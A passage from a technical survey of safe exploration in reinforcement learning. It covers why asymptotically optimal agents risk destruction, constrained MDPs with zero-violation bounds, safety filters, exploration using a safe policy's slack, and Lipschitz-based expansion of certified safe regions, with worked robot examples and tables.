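Completing a ten-step expedition therefore requires ten separate decisions to explore. If Inq committed to whole expeditions, its value would drop sharply each time it began a long one. The prior contains finite uncertainty, so the agent has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring falls to zero. By then, the agent can predict the result of any course of action within its horizon. The theorem requires this horizon to stay bounded, which a constant discount factor ensures.

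### Why the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* proves a theorem about the drawback of these guarantees. The theorem assumes that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and that the true environment is computable and satisfies the No Heaven assumption. This assumption states that, with probability 1, no course of action has a value approaching 1, the maximum. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not throughout most of its planning horizon.

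The conclusion is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if there are a recognisable kind of situation, a computable plan, a number of steps k and a probability ε above zero that meet two conditions:

- The situation keeps recurring forever.
- Following the plan for k steps from that situation causes the event with probability at least ε.

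"Recognisable" means a program can tell from the history whether the situation has arisen. If no such combination exists, the event has become inaccessible.

Suppose a delivery robot passes an open lift shaft every morning, and a step to the left would have a 1% chance of wrecking it. Its destruction is then accessible. If someone bricks up the shaft and nothing else could wreck the robot, its destruction becomes inaccessible.

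The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose the robot steps left ten times, survives, and never steps left again. Now imagine a world that behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh step left, after which every reward is the maximum. This world is computable, so the robot must approach optimal behaviour there too. Because it never takes the eleventh step, its experience is the same in both worlds, and by the No Heaven assumption its value stays below 1. In the imagined world, stepping left would be worth 1, so each morning the robot passes the shaft, it falls short of the optimum by an amount that does not shrink to zero. This contradicts strong optimality. The same argument applies to any finite number of attempts, and induction extends it to plans of several steps.

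The robot must therefore step left repeatedly for as long as it can. Its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, which approaches zero as the attempts continue.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. The theorem covers every event, so the same reasoning applies to the destruction of the building the robot works in. It would be strange to call a chess program "incapacitated" because its destruction is inaccessible, but an agent in the physical world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

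For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker: the event happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. An event is regularly accessible if the dangerous situation makes up a positive share of all steps in the long run, as when the robot passes a shaft every thousand steps. If the robot passes the shaft only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, that is just 20 times in the first million steps, and the share shrinks toward zero, so a weakly optimal robot could ignore the shaft forever.

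### Testing the premises

A designer might try to avoid the theorem's conclusion by deliberately breaking the No Heaven assumption, setting the maximum reward at a level the agent can easily reach and keep. Cohen and colleagues reply that an agent able to recognise this could stop exploring, which would amount to freezing its policy. They add that the asymptotically optimal agents known so far try everything even where the assumption fails.

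The danger is easiest to see in a newer agent, AIQI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that AIQI is strongly optimal to within any chosen tolerance. AIQI learns to predict its own future rewards without modelling the environment, and the proof assumes that its predictor gives some prior probability to the true pattern of rewards under its own behaviour. AIQI also acts at random on a fixed fraction of steps, which the theorem limits to at most 1 in 10,000 for a tolerance of 0.1 and γ = 0.99. If AIQI always faced two buttons, one of them fatal, and acted at random as often as that limit allows, it would press the fatal one within 20,000 steps on average, whatever it had learned. This calculation does not need the No Heaven assumption.

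A stronger objection is to the requirement that the agent succeed in *every* computable environment. In the replies to *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, a post about the theorem on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that this includes worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow, which people know enough to ignore. The post's author answered that even under more realistic uncertainty, the agent must either give up knowledge or risk destruction. The objection is valid to a point, because the proof fails if the agent can rule out the imagined worlds. But those worlds are identical to the real one until the next attempt. To rule them out, the agent must already know that no reward lies at the bottom of the shaft, which is the kind of thing it was supposed to learn.

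An agent could also give up asymptotic optimality. Wei Dai asked in the same discussion why the lesson was not to build Bayes-optimal agents, which can decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk. The author replied that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, so knowing that an agent is Bayes-optimal tells us little about how much it will explore. The example with the two actions supports both points. The agent's caution was sensible given its prior, but a different prior could have kept it experimenting, and no theorem establishes which prior is right.

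Rohin Shah suggested a middle course, in which an agent with a good model can explore where it is unsure of the reward but confident that nothing will go permanently wrong, as people do when they try a new dish. The agent gives up any large reward it could find only through a dangerous experiment, and its safety depends on where its confidence comes from.

The theorem also covers only dangers that recur with at least a fixed probability ε, because the definition of accessibility requires this. Suppose the nth pass by the shaft carries a risk of only 1/(n + 1)², and the robot has no other way to wreck itself. Even if it steps to the left every time, it survives forever with probability one half. The theorem shows that a strongly optimal agent eventually meets one of the two fates, but it sets no limit on how long this takes, so it can't be used to estimate the risk over a working life.

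Even with these limits, the result goes beyond the familiar fact that agents built for sublinear regret in trap-free MDPs fall into traps when traps exist. It shows that even asymptotic optimality, a weaker requirement than sublinear regret, is enough to ruin the agent.

### Recoverability or a different goal

Plaut and colleagues put this approach in their first category, as a less obvious way of assuming that all errors are recoverable. Taken literally, the classification doesn't fit, because He and colleagues changed the goal instead of assuming that errors can be undone. Their theorem covers every finite MDP, including the two-door world, where the agent can undo nothing.

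Still, one good reason for the classification is that a small shortfall implies high reward only if errors are recoverable. This is why Leike and colleagues needed their recoverability condition to derive sublinear regret from asymptotic optimality. In the two-door world, an agent can have no shortfall after its first step and still lose T − 1 points.

The other reason is that discounting limits the loss from an error, much as the diameter did in communicating MDPs. With rewards between 0 and 1, no shortfall can exceed 1/(1 − γ), however long the run. At γ = 0.99, the agent loses 99 points by entering Hell. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases this loss to 9,999, the same as the ordinary regret for a run of 10,000 steps, so the measure reflects the full harm. But even without its constants and logarithms, the bound of order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 is then about 245 million for three states and two actions,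 while the largest possible sum of shortfalls is 100 million. The guarantee is informative only while the agent's horizon is short compared with the run, just as a bound for communicating MDPs is informative only while the diameter is small compared with the run.

Plaut and colleagues are therefore right about the value of these theorems when errors are permanent, though "a change of goal" describes the theorems more accurately. The difference matters when checking a guarantee because a theorem for communicating MDPs includes a condition that the two-door world visibly fails, while a theorem about shortfalls may include no condition on the environment and so can look more general. For a shortfall theorem, the reader has to check whether V\* is evaluated at the states the agent reached or at those the reference policy would have reached.

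## Knowing the safety rule or one safe policy in advance

Plaut and colleagues' second category is prior knowledge, which ranges from a complete rule about dangerous actions to a single known safe policy. In the simplest case, the agent knows which door leads to Hell and can take the other one.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

Most of this work uses constrained MDPs, which keep the reward and add a separate cost and a limit on that cost. In the version used by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, the agent acts in episodes of H steps, each step has a cost c between 0 and 1, and the task is to

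maximise E[r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H)] subject to E[c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_H, a_H)] ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit. A policy is safe if its expected cost per episode is at most τ, and regret compares the agent with the best safe policy. Because cost is separate from reward, a delivery robot cannot make up for a crash by delivering more parcels. If an episode costs 1 when the robot crashes and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a crash.

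Many algorithms for constrained MDPs exceed the limit while they learn, and their theorems bound only the total excess. If that total is a plain sum, cautious episodes offset reckless ones. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) objects that avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash. Counting only the episodes above the limit prevents this offsetting, but a bound of order √K over K episodes still allows about 100 crashes beyond the limit in 10,000 episodes. Liu and colleagues therefore aim for zero violation, meaning that with high probability the agent's policy is safe in every episode.

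Zero violation offers little protection if the limit is generous. A robot that crashes in one episode out of ten never violates a limit of 0.10. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that constrained MDPs in general have this problem, because a limit on expected cost permits rare catastrophes in individual runs. They require the probability of failure to be exactly zero, which corresponds to a constrained MDP with a limit of zero. To rule out catastrophe, the agent must never exceed the limit, and the limit must be zero or close to it.

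### Checking each action before the agent takes it

At one extreme, the agent knows exactly which actions cause catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues cite 2022 and 2023 work by Weiye Zhao and colleagues as examples. More often, a program checks each proposed action against a model of the system. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) found 47 papers that guarantee safety this way during both training and use.

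The checker may reject harmless actions, but it must never approve a dangerous one. It must also account for later steps, because a robot rolling quickly towards a lift shaft may already be unable to stop. It approves an action only if every possible next state is safe and has at least one approved action. If the robot starts in a state with an approved action, then by induction it will always have one.

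Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to enforce the check. Suppose a robot at a junction would turn left with probability 0.5, go straight with 0.3 and turn right with 0.2, and the left turn leads into the shaft.

- **Action masking** removes the left turn before the robot chooses and rescales the other probabilities, to 0.6 for straight and 0.4 for right.
- **Action replacement** lets the robot choose the left turn and then substitutes a safe action. If the substitute is random, the probabilities become 0.55 and 0.45. It can also be a fixed emergency manoeuvre, such as braking.
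- **Action projection** substitutes the safe action closest to the one the robot chose. If the robot steers 30 degrees to the left and only 10 degrees is safe, it turns 10 degrees. This requires a measure of distance between actions, and it makes the robot try actions at the edge of the safe range especially often.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. The unchecked algorithms violated the safety rule even after their performance had levelled off, while the checked ones never did. On the quadrotor, action replacement earned the most reward on average. Penalizing each rejected proposal improved the results further, and the agents then did better than the average unchecked agent. The perfect safety record was expected because the quadrotor's random disturbances came from the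 same bounded range that the checker assumed.

Outside a simulator, the model is hard to obtain. It can be much simpler than the real system, but it must include every outcome that matters for safety. Without such a model, these methods don't apply. Computation is another obstacle. One powerful method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, becomes infeasible beyond about four state dimensions, and even a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane has six. Engineers also often weaken the safety rule, for example by not counting a crash that another driver made unavoidable.

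### Whether a safety filter reduces performance

A safety filter is a program that overrides unsafe actions. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not prevent an agent from learning the best behaviour, contrary to what many researchers have assumed.

They define Ω\* as the largest set of states within which the agent can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of Ω\*. The agent then learns as if the filter were part of its environment, and the theorem has three conclusions:

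1. The agent never leaves Ω\* during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
3. A policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy in the original one, provided it runs through the same filter.

The two optima are equal because a perfect filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and everything it outputs is safe. The agent can therefore match the best safe policy but cannot do better.

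An overcautious filter gives the same safety but can reduce reward. If it keeps the robot five metres from the shaft and the only corridor passes two metres from it, the robot never learns to deliver to the far side of the building. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend the most permissive safe filter available. In their tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks, filtered agents had no violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered agents.

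The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that the agent starts inside Ω\*. To build such a filter, a designer must know which states could follow each action, but not how likely they are. In the two-door world, this means knowing which door leads to Hell, so the designer has already solved the agent's problem.

A filter also protects only against failures that its designer listed. If the robot can roll down a one-way ramp into a district with few parcels, the filter lets it do so because this is not a listed failure, even though the loss of reward is permanent. The theorem does not bound this loss, since it concerns the policy the agent eventually learns, not regret along the way.

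### Knowing which states are unsafe but not what leads to them

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) assumes less prior knowledge. An engineer labels the unsafe states, such as a car touching a pedestrian, but does not say which other states make them unavoidable. For example, a car may be moving too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable.

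They assume that the dynamics are deterministic and that an irrecoverable state leads to an unsafe one within H\* steps, whatever the agent does. For the car, H\* is at most the number of steps it needs to stop.

This assumption tells them how large a penalty must be to deter the agent. In their modified MDP, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C on every step. Before the penalty starts, a doomed agent can collect the maximum reward r_max for at most H\* steps. A safe action guarantees at least the minimum reward r_min forever. With discount factor γ, the safe action is always better if

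C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^(H\*) − r_max.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty C must exceed about 0.11 if the maximum delay H\* is 10 steps, 1.7 if it is 100, and 23,000 if it is 1,000. Without a limit on the delay, no finite penalty would be enough for every state, because discounting makes a sufficiently distant disaster negligible.

The agent still has to predict where its actions lead. The theorem assumes it has a model that lists a set of possible next states for each action, always including the true one. The agent evaluates each action by the worst state in that action's set. If some action's worst-case value is at least the value of receiving r_min forever, the action with the highest worst-case value is safe.

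In unfamiliar situations, the sets may have to be so large that no action meets this condition. In the two-door example, the agent knows that Hell is bad but not which door leads there, so each door's set contains both Heaven and Hell. Both worst-case values are therefore too low, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The practical version of the algorithm departs from the theorem by acting at random at first to collect data and by averaging over several learned models instead of assuming the worst. On four simulated robots, it earned competitive rewards with fewer violations than several other safe-learning methods, though some violations still occurred. The experiments therefore support looking a few steps ahead as a way to reduce accidents, but they do not test the guarantee.

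### Exploring with the slack of one safe policy

Suppose the agent cannot check actions in advance but knows one strictly safe policy, whose expected cost is below the limit. The difference between the limit and this cost is the policy's slack. Stradi and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because many systems have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no rules. They also cite a proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret while staying safe in every round, even in a bandit problem.

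Stradi and colleagues' algorithm, S-OPS, uses the slack to explore. At the start of each episode, it chooses at random between the safe policy and an untested one, and then follows its choice for the whole episode. Suppose the limit is 0.10, the safe policy has an expected cost of 0.06, and the worst possible cost of an episode is 1. If the agent uses the untested policy with probability q, it stays within the limit as long as

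0.06(1 − q) + 1·q ≤ 0.10, so q ≤ 0.04/0.94 ≈ 0.043.

The agent can therefore use a policy it knows nothing about in roughly 43 of every 1,000 episodes. In general, q is the slack divided by the difference between the worst cost and the safe policy's cost. If an episode could cost 100, q would fall to about 0.0004, or one episode in 2,500. If the safe policy's cost were exactly 0.10, leaving no slack, or if the cost had no upper bound, q would be zero and the agent could not explore.

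As the agent observes costs, it can replace the worst case with an upper confidence bound, which is a high estimate that the true cost is very unlikely to exceed. It can then use the new policy more often:

| Upper bound on the new policy's cost | Largest allowed probability of using it |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.3% |
| 0.50 | 9.1% |
| 0.20 | 29% |
| 0.14 | 50% |
| 0.10 or less | 100% |

S-OPS uses low estimates of cost when it selects a policy to try, so that it does not exclude any policy that might be safe. It uses high estimates when it sets how often to try that policy.

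Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OptPess-LP, runs the safe policy until its high estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint (0.08 in the example) between the true cost and the limit. From then on, it follows the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those whose high cost estimate is within the limit, rather than randomising between two whole policies. A policy can meet this limit and still include a poorly understood action if it uses that action rarely enough, so the slack again allows a little exploration.

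In both algorithms, the agent explores by accepting some extra risk of harm. If a cost of 1 means a crash, the safe policy in the example crashes in 60 of every 1,000 episodes, and the limit allows 100, so exploration can cause up to 40 more. The untested policy could crash every time the agent uses it without violating the limit.

The two-door world shows the consequence if it also has a bench where the agent can sit without reward or risk, the agent returns to the doors after each episode, and the probability of entering Hell is limited to 0.10 per episode. The agent can sit on the bench with probability 0.9 and open the left door with probability 0.1. On average, it first opens the door in the tenth episode, and it then knows which door is right. If the left door leads to Hell, the agent is practically certain to enter Hell once in a long run, even though it never exceeds the limit.

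### How regret depends on slack

An agent with little slack must rely on the safe policy for longer, even if that policy earns very little. Write d for the known policy's slack and S and A for the numbers of states and actions. Liu and colleagues prove that, over K episodes, OptPess-LP has zero violation with high probability and regret of order

H³·√(S³AK)/d + H⁵S³A/min(d, d²),

ignoring logarithms.

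Stradi and colleagues study a harder problem, in which the rewards can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Their bound for S-OPS is of order √K/d² when d is below 1, leaving out other factors. They also prove a lower bound of order √K/ρ, where ρ is the largest slack of any policy.

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) closes this gap. It shows that S-OPS actually has regret of order √K/d, and it introduces an algorithm, MA-OPS, that first searches for a policy with more slack. During the search, MA-OPS runs candidate policies with a small enough probability to stay within the limit, as S-OPS does. It keeps a high estimate of ρ and a low estimate of the candidate's slack. When the low estimate reaches half the high one, it stops searching and uses the candidate as its new safe policy. The search takes on the order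 of 1/(dρ) episodes.

In the running example, d is 0.04. Suppose some other policy has a cost of only 0.02, so that ρ is 0.08. For a million episodes, the bounds compare as follows if all other factors are left out:

| Algorithm and analysis | Order of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| S-OPS, Stradi and colleagues | √K/d² | 625,000 |
| OptPess-LP, Liu and colleagues | √K/d + 1/d² | 25,600 |
| S-OPS, Zuo and Stradi | √K/d | 25,000 |
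| MA-OPS, Zuo and Stradi | √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) | 12,800 |

The values are useful only for comparison because they omit large factors. OptPess-LP also solves the easier problem, in which the reward function stays the same.

Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can improve on the MA-OPS bound by more than logarithmic factors. Their argument for the term 1/(dρ) resembles the two-door argument. Two worlds differ only in which of two attractive actions has the lower cost. A policy that is safe in both worlds can take these actions with a total probability of at most about d/ρ. Each use gives the agent about ρ² units of information about which world it is in, so it gains about dρ units per episode and needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to tell the worlds apart. The slack lets the agent learn a little in each episode, which it could not do in the original two-door problem.

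If the agent knows only that a strictly safe policy exists, it has to break the limit while searching for one. Liu and colleagues and Stradi and colleagues both give algorithms for this case that keep total violation below a constant, regardless of the number of episodes. But the constant can be large. Stradi and colleagues' bound grows as 1/ρ⁴, and that factor alone is about 24,000 when ρ is 0.08.

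### When the limit is zero

Costs cannot be negative, so a policy's slack can never exceed the limit. If the limit is zero, even a completely harmless policy has no slack. The agent must then give any untested policy zero probability and keep using its known safe policy forever, and the regret bounds require division by zero. Liu and colleagues exclude this case by requiring τ to be positive.

A very small limit causes nearly the same problem. Suppose the safe policy is harmless, so that its slack equals the limit, and the worst cost is 1. A regret bound of order √K/d is informative only when it is below K, which requires more than 1/d² episodes:

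| Limit on crashes per episode | Initial share of untested episodes | Episodes before the bound is informative | Crashes the limit allows by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 1 trillion | 1 million |

A stricter limit makes each episode safer, but it delays the guarantee so much that the total number of crashes allowed before then increases.

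A designer who wants at most one expected crash in a robot's working life of K episodes must set the limit at 1/K or lower. The slack is then at most 1/K, so √K/d is at least K^1.5, which is greater than K for any life longer than one episode. The robot could try a completely unknown policy only about once in its life. Slack can therefore allow exploration when some accidents are tolerable, but not when a single accident is unacceptable.

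A safety filter evaluates an action before the agent tries it, so it does not have this problem. Without a filter, the agent needs other evidence about untried actions, such as their similarity to actions it already knows to be safe.

### Resets and observed costs

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues point out that results based on a strictly safe policy also require periodic resets and observed costs. The guarantees in this section have the following requirements:

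| Work | Prior knowledge | Needs resets? | Needs observed costs? | Can handle a limit of zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and colleagues | A model covering every dangerous outcome | Not for safety | No | Yes |
| Oh and colleagues | A perfect filter | Not for safety | No | Yes |
| Thomas and colleagues | Unsafe states, H\* and a model that always includes the true next state | Not for the theorem | No | Yes, if its condition holds |
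| Liu and colleagues | A strictly safe policy and its cost | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stradi and colleagues | A strictly safe policy and its cost | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zuo and Stradi | A strictly safe policy and an upper bound on its cost | Yes | Yes | No |

The last three results also rely on recoverability, because each episode begins with a reset. Stradi and colleagues mention self-driving cars that must avoid crashing, but in their model a car that crashes returns to its starting point for the next episode. Without resets, an untested policy that leads into a trap would end learning. An agent that runs such a policy with probability 0.043 per episode has only about an 11% chance of avoiding the trap for 50 episodes.

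The assumption that the agent sees the cost of each action it takes is also substantial, because any harm must be measurable right away. If a medical agent prescribes a drug whose side effects appear a year later, it records a cost of zero and becomes more confident that the prescription is safe.

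## Starting from what is known to be safe and moving outward

An agent with no safety filter and no tolerance for accidents may still know that one region is safe or that it can always decline to act. This is much less than knowing the whole safety rule. To learn what else is safe, the agent also needs a reason to believe that danger changes gradually, so that a measurement in a safe place is evidence about nearby places.

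### How one measurement certifies a neighbourhood

The usual way to make "gradually" exact is Lipschitz continuity. A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for every x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between x and x′. The constant L is the fastest rate at which f can change.

Suppose a robot drives along a straight track and tips over where the slope exceeds 30 degrees. It knows that the slope changes by at most 2 degrees per metre, so L is 2. At its starting point it measures a slope of 20 degrees, which leaves a margin of 10. The slope therefore cannot exceed 30 degrees within 10/2 = 5 metres, and the robot knows this ground is safe before driving on it. In fact, though the robot doesn't know it, the slope rises by 1 degree per metre. If the robot keeps driving to the edge of the certified ground and measuring again, this happens:

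| Position | Measured slope | Margin | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 20° | 10° | 5 m |
| 5 m | 25° | 5° | 7.5 m |
| 7.5 m | 27.5° | 2.5° | 8.75 m |
| 8.75 m | 28.75° | 1.25° | 9.375 m |

The robot halves its remaining distance to the danger point at 10 metres each time, so it never passes it. Measurement error makes it stop sooner. If a reading may be wrong by 1 degree, the robot has to subtract 1 degree from each margin, so it never gets beyond 9 metres even if its readings are accurate.

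The distance that a measurement certifies as safe depends on L. If L were 20, the first measurement would certify only half a metre. If the robot wrongly believed that L was 0.5, the same measurement would seem to certify 20 metres, and the robot would tip over soon after the tenth metre. At a sheer drop, no finite L is valid because the slope jumps at the edge.

### Exploring only while there is a way back

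*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return, because a state can be harmless in itself but impossible to leave. Moldovan and Abbeel compare a safe agent to skiers who avoid a slope into a valley with no lift, and to novice pilots who keep a model helicopter low enough to land it at any moment.

The agent has a home state and a Bayesian belief about how the world works. It follows an exploration policy until someone recalls it at a random time, then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is safe at level 0.98, for example, if some return policy would bring the agent home with probability at least 0.98, averaged over the belief, the recall time and chance events. A crashed helicopter cannot fly home, so the definition covers destruction as well as traps. It doesn't cover every permanent loss, because a robot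 that gets home with a damaged motor has still returned.

The agent has to commit to one return policy without knowing which world it is in. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, a state has two possible routes home, and the agent believes each is equally likely to be the one that works. A way back exists in both worlds, but going to that state is unsafe because, as in the two-door problem, the agent doesn't know which route to take.

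Averaging the possible worlds into one simplifies the calculation but can hide the danger. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. The averaged gate opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that kept trying would be certain to get through eventually, when in fact there is a 50% chance that the gate will never open.

Without that shortcut, Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets a given safety level is NP-hard, so an efficient general method would also efficiently solve every problem in NP. Their proof turns a logic problem, 3SAT, into a map. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies at least one condition in every clause. On the map, each clause is a row of three gates, and the robot must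 pass through one gate per row to get home. The hidden values of the variables determine which gates are open, and one variable may control gates in several rows. The robot has some chance of getting home exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

Moldovan and Abbeel make the problem tractable by using the averaged world after all, with a penalty for uncertainty:

σ(s, a) = sum over s′ of E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))]

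Here P is the true transition probability, which the agent doesn't know. p is the average of P under the agent's belief, and E averages over that belief. The penalty is zero if the agent knows exactly where the action leads.

If the robot believes a gate is open with probability 0.9, the penalty for each attempt is −0.18. The robot's calculated chance v of getting home through the gate satisfies v = 0.9 + 0.1v − 0.18, so v is 0.8. The true chance is 0.9, so the method overestimates the probability of failure by a factor of two. For a gate with even odds of being open, it calculates a chance of zero instead of one half. The method never overestimates the chance of success, so any policy that passes the test is safe under the agent's belief, but some safe policies fail it.

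The agent first finds the best return policy, an ordinary MDP problem, and then the most informative exploration policy that meets the safety level, a constrained MDP problem. It repeats both calculations after every step because each observation changes its belief.

### What caution did for a simulated Mars rover

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on elevation data for an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees, so many descents were irreversible. Over 15,000 steps, its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell by these amounts:

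| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no requirement to be able to return soon got stuck in a crater and learned little more. Averaging the possible worlds without the penalty worked just as badly, even with a required 0.98 chance of return. Among the rovers with a proper return requirement, those that took more risk learned more. No policy could meet a required chance of 1.

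The table shows how much the rovers learned on one stretch of terrain but doesn't give a failure rate. The guarantee holds only if the belief is accurate. It also applies to each plan separately, with the rover's current state as the new home each time. If 50 plans in a row each carried the full 2% risk allowed, independently of one another, the rover would have only about a 36% chance of being able to return every time.

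### Expanding the safe region

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined the requirement that the agent can always return to safety with the assumption that danger changes gradually between states. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes the agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state s has a safety value r(s), and the agent must visit only states where r(s) is at least h. It starts in a small set of states that it knows to be safe and can move between, and it can take a noisy measurement of r at each state it visits.

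SafeMDP models r with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every state, with narrower margins near the places the agent has measured. Subtracting the margin gives a lower bound l(s). A new state s joins the safe set if it passes three tests:

1. **Safety.** Some state s′ already in the set has l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h.
2. **Reachability.** The agent can get from the set to s with one action.
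3. **Return.** The agent can get from s back to the set, passing only through states that meet the safety test.

A flat ledge just below the track might pass the first two tests, since the robot can drop onto it, and fail the third.

Within the safe set, the agent looks for states where a favourable measurement would certify more states as safe. It picks the one whose safety value is most uncertain and takes the shortest safe path there. It stops when the remaining uncertainty at all such states is at most a chosen tolerance ε.

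Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state. With the same probability, after a finite number of measurements it has certified as safe every state that any algorithm could certify from that starting set with accuracy ε. Their bound on the number of measurements grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples the bound.

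The agent fully explores what it can safely reach, which may be much less than everything that is safe. If a ravine cuts off a safe plateau, the agent never goes there, however much reward the plateau holds. A theorem of this kind therefore compares the agent with the best behaviour inside the safely reachable region, and does not bound its regret against a policy that crosses the ravine safely.

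Turchetta and colleagues also used Martian terrain, an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. They removed parts of the algorithm to see what each contributed. Without the return test, the rover soon reached a place with no safe way onward. Without the safety test, it crossed the crater's rim and eventually attempted an unsafe move. When it kept both tests but ignored which measurements would expand the safe set, it stayed safe but explored only a small area. The full algorithm explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in the same 525 iterations, without attempting an unsafe move.

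The comparison is good evidence that an agent needs both tests, but weaker evidence for the theorem, because the experiment used much narrower margins of error than the theorem requires. The theorem's formula for their width contains the factor 300·log³(t/δ), which is about 130,000 after 100 measurements if δ is 0.05. Turchetta and colleagues replaced the whole formula with 2, to show that less conservative settings could be safe in practice. They also used the Gaussian process directly to certify states, and L only to decide where to measure.

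### Where the constant comes from

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined SafeOpt, which SafeMDP extends, and related algorithms. They found that every known implementation replaced the theoretical margins with a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. When they tested a fixed factor of 2 on randomly generated functions, the true function fell outside the margins in a significant proportion of cases.

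The correct formula is also hard to use because it requires an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, a measure of how irregular the function is relative to the model's assumptions. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently have no way to derive this bound from what they know about a machine. They propose certifying states using only a known L and a known limit on measurement error, as the robot on the track did. Engineers can sometimes get L from physics or an accurate simulation.

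L cannot be estimated safely by trial and error in the real system. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating it takes measurements, and the agent must already know that the places it measures are safe. Assuming a very large L avoids this problem, but then the agent hardly moves.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, follow a similar approach in MDPs whose transitions the agent knows. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, replaces the Gaussian process with an average of nearby measurements. The safety proof is a short induction. If all the states certified so far are safe and the lower bounds are correct, then a newly certified state s has

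r(s) ≥ r(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h,

so it is safe too. Averaging over a radius λ adds L·λ to the margin of error, and no amount of data removes this part.

On Martian terrain where a sixth of the squares were unsafe, CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations and finished exploring in 0.79 seconds. An algorithm based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. However, Murali and colleagues used the same L of 0.08 on Mars as on their randomly generated maps, so the test doesn't show how a designer would find a valid L for new terrain.

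### When the agent doesn't know where actions lead

SafeMDP requires the agent to know the result of every action, which many agents don't. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) applies the Lipschitz assumption to the transitions between states. Taking action a in state s always has the same result, f(s, a), which the agent doesn't know until it tries. The agent does know two constants, L_s and L_a, which limit how much results can differ. Taking the same action in two states a distance d apart leads to results at most L_s·d apart, and taking two actions a distance d apart in the same state leads to results at most L_a·d apart.

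Each observed move therefore limits the possible results of similar moves. Suppose that everything between 0 and 3 metres is safe, that L_s is 1.5, and that the action "left" took the robot from 3 metres to 2 metres. From 3.4 metres, "left" must take the robot to within 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 metres of the 2-metre mark, so it would land between 1.4 and 2.6 metres. That whole range is safe, so 3.4 metres is safe as well. The same calculation shows that every position up to about 3.67 metres is safe. From 3.8 metres, the robot would land between 0.8 and 3.2 metres, which is inside this larger safe region, so 3.8 metres is also safe. Repeating the calculation extends the safe region to about 4.33 metres without another move. From any further out, the robot might land below 0 metres, which it doesn't know to be safe, so it has to observe another move before it can extend the region further.

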